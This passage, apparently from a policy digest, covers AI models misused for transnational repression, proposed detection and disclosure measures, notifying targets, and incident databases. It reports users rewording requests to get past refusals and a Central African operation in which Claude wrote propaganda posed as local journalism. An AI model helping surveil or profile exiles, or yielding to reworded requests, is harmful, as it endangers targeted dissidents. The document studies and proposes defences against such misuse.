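Pundyk and colleagues think the cases show AI replacing some of the linguists, analysts and engineers whom digital repression used to need. A model can also turn the scattered traces that a diaspora leaves online into reports on who knows whom, where people are and how someone might put pressure on them. Once an agency makes this routine, a few staff can oversee a steady supply of reports, which can then support physical surveillance, coercion or the recruitment of informants. The researchers note, however, that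 Anthropic's report doesn't show that any of this reconnaissance led to a physical attack.

They also point out that the report covers what one company could detect over a short period. They still value it because most earlier warnings about AI and transnational repression were based on what the technology could do, with few real cases to draw on. For instance, ECNL's *How AI is powering transnational repression* (2026), a March study by a European non-profit that works on civil-society law, had already concluded that AI had "dramatically escalated" the problem.

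The researchers want AI companies to treat transnational repression as a separate category from domestic surveillance and influence campaigns. They base their demands on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should address the harm they are involved in. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may be encountering similar operations, but outsiders can't tell without standardised reports. A common format would at least let readers compare what each company found and how it responded.

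To detect misuse, Pundyk and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that combine social media monitoring, locating people, profiling their weaknesses and guessing their politics, rather than relying on obvious keywords. If each activity occurred independently in 5% of honest accounts, only about six accounts in a million would show all four. In practice, however, some of these activities go together. A political campaign might monitor posts and guess people's views, and human rights investigators monitor posts and work out where videos were filmed. Profiling people's weaknesses is probably the most useful sign of the four, because few honest users need to know which exile is short of money or has relatives in Xinjiang.

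Looking at whole accounts would also help to catch users who get past a refusal by rewording the request. The researchers criticise safeguards for allowing this.

*生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the digest's Chinese edition, reports that researchers want companies to keep detailed records of incidents after a ban, including the data behind their attributions. Lawsuits and criminal investigations have already followed cases in which digital repression led to physical harm. Records may have to be kept for years, since Access Now published the Egyptian case more than two years after the last message to the two men. But the records would include the files that the operator had compiled on the victims, so storing them creates a new risk for the same people. The researchers acknowledge that what a company should keep depends on local law and remains disputed.

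The digest found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI by 8 November. Anthropic's September report meets part of the demand for disclosure, but it came out a month before the proposals, so it isn't a reply to them.

### Notifying people who are not customers

Pundyk and colleagues also want companies to warn the people an operation targets. Google and Apple already warn users they believe state-backed attackers have targeted. Apple's warning led an activist in Serbia to a forensic laboratory, which confirmed an infection the activist could not have seen.

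Apple could send that warning because the activist was its customer. The people in the Iranian or Chinese files may never have used Claude. Anthropic may know a person's name, social media account or place of birth but have no safe way to reach them. A message about secret surveillance from an unfamiliar American company would also resemble the deceptive messages that exiles learn to ignore. If a government is already watching the person's phone, its operators could learn from the warning that someone has discovered them.

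The researchers therefore suggest warning whole communities, in formats and languages that their members can understand. Such warnings are more useful in some cases than in others. The Chinese requests included the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and the organisers could have changed the route if warned. But a general notice to Uyghurs abroad that someone may be profiling them gives each reader little to act on. It may even do some harm, since the researchers' earlier interviews found that such threats make people censor themselves and withdraw from activism.

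Anthropic warned the organisations attacked by GTG-1002. In the surveillance chapter, it says it shared information with industry partners and authorities where appropriate, but it doesn't mention warning the targets. Telling the authorities is a poor substitute for warning the targets when a state is spying on its own citizens, as in Mali. A company could instead pass the details to a group such as Access Now, whose 24-hour helpline serves activists and journalists in ten languages. Such a group may already know the people concerned and how to reach them safely. The group would need enough staff for the extra cases, and the company would need a lawful way to share personal data.

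### A tip from All Eyes on Wagner

At least one AI company has acted on a tip from a civil-society group. INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project, which investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner and its successors, tipped off Anthropic about an operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic started an internal review in response, and the project's reporting independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Anthropic then removed the account and built automatic checks for similar behaviour.

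The case involved propaganda, not intrusion. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, had Claude write pro-Russian material for a local radio station and make it look like the work of a Central African journalist. All Eyes on Wagner had already reported that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. Claude refused the operation's most aggressive request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

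The investigators could study the station and its owners, while Anthropic could see who was writing the scripts. AI companies also help one another in this way, as when a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a smaller influence campaign in Kenya.

In a case involving Russian state media, Anthropic found a published post that matched Claude's text exactly. A similar search might work for attacks on individuals. With the victim's consent, a helpline could send a deceptive message the victim had received to several AI companies and ask each to search its records for the same words. A match would connect the victim to a documented use of a model, which neither the helpline nor the company can do alone. The search would fail if the attacker had edited the text or used a private model, or if the company had deleted the conversation, so finding no match would prove little. Companies would also have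 to prevent anyone from using this service to identify honest customers.

### What incident databases can and cannot count

Two public databases try to collect all kinds of harmful events involving AI, including misuse by attackers. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs one of them, the AI Incident Database, which covers events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. They record who allegedly developed the system, who used it and who suffered harm. Some entries also have labels from more detailed classification schemes.

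The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, relies more on automation. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find news articles, group those about the same event, and label them by features such as the type of harm, its severity and the people affected. The OECD distinguishes incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm.

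The distinction between hazards and incidents is sensible but hard to apply to surveillance. Claude's guidance on the ten Chinese citizens might count as a hazard if the police never used it and as an incident if they detained someone. An editor or a program that reads news articles can't find out which happened.

Both databases also depend on how accurately the press reports an event. Some coverage of GTG-1002 confused the group's targets with its victims. In OpenAI's February case, the official had described a campaign against dissidents to ChatGPT, but The Online Citizen's headline refers to a campaign against them "through ChatGPT data", which could lead a program to conclude that someone had used ChatGPT's data to find them. Human editors are more likely than programs to notice such mistakes, but they can handle fewer articles. Neither editors nor programs can correct an error that every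 newspaper has copied from the same company report.

Attacks in which nobody can establish the use of AI will mostly be missing. The number of events that reach a database each year is roughly

R = N · d · c · s,

where N is the number of AI-enabled attacks, d the share that someone discloses as AI-enabled, c the share of those that the press covers, and s the share of the covered events that an editor or program correctly selects. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks, companies disclose 2% of them, newspapers cover half of those, and the database selects 80% of the covered events. It then records eight. If companies disclose twice as many the next year, the database records 16, even though the number of attacks hasn't changed.

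A comparison between companies could make the more open ones look worse. Anthropic has published more detailed cases of intrusion and surveillance than its competitors, so Claude may appear in a database more often than another model that attackers misuse just as much. Attacks with privately run models would hardly appear at all, because there is no provider to disclose them.

The databases are still useful for finding cases and the articles about them. They would be more useful for studying attacks if each entry recorded who established that an attack took place and who established that a model was involved. For the Egyptian journalists, the first field would list Access Now and Lookout, and the second would be empty. For most of the surveillance cases, both fields would list Anthropic.
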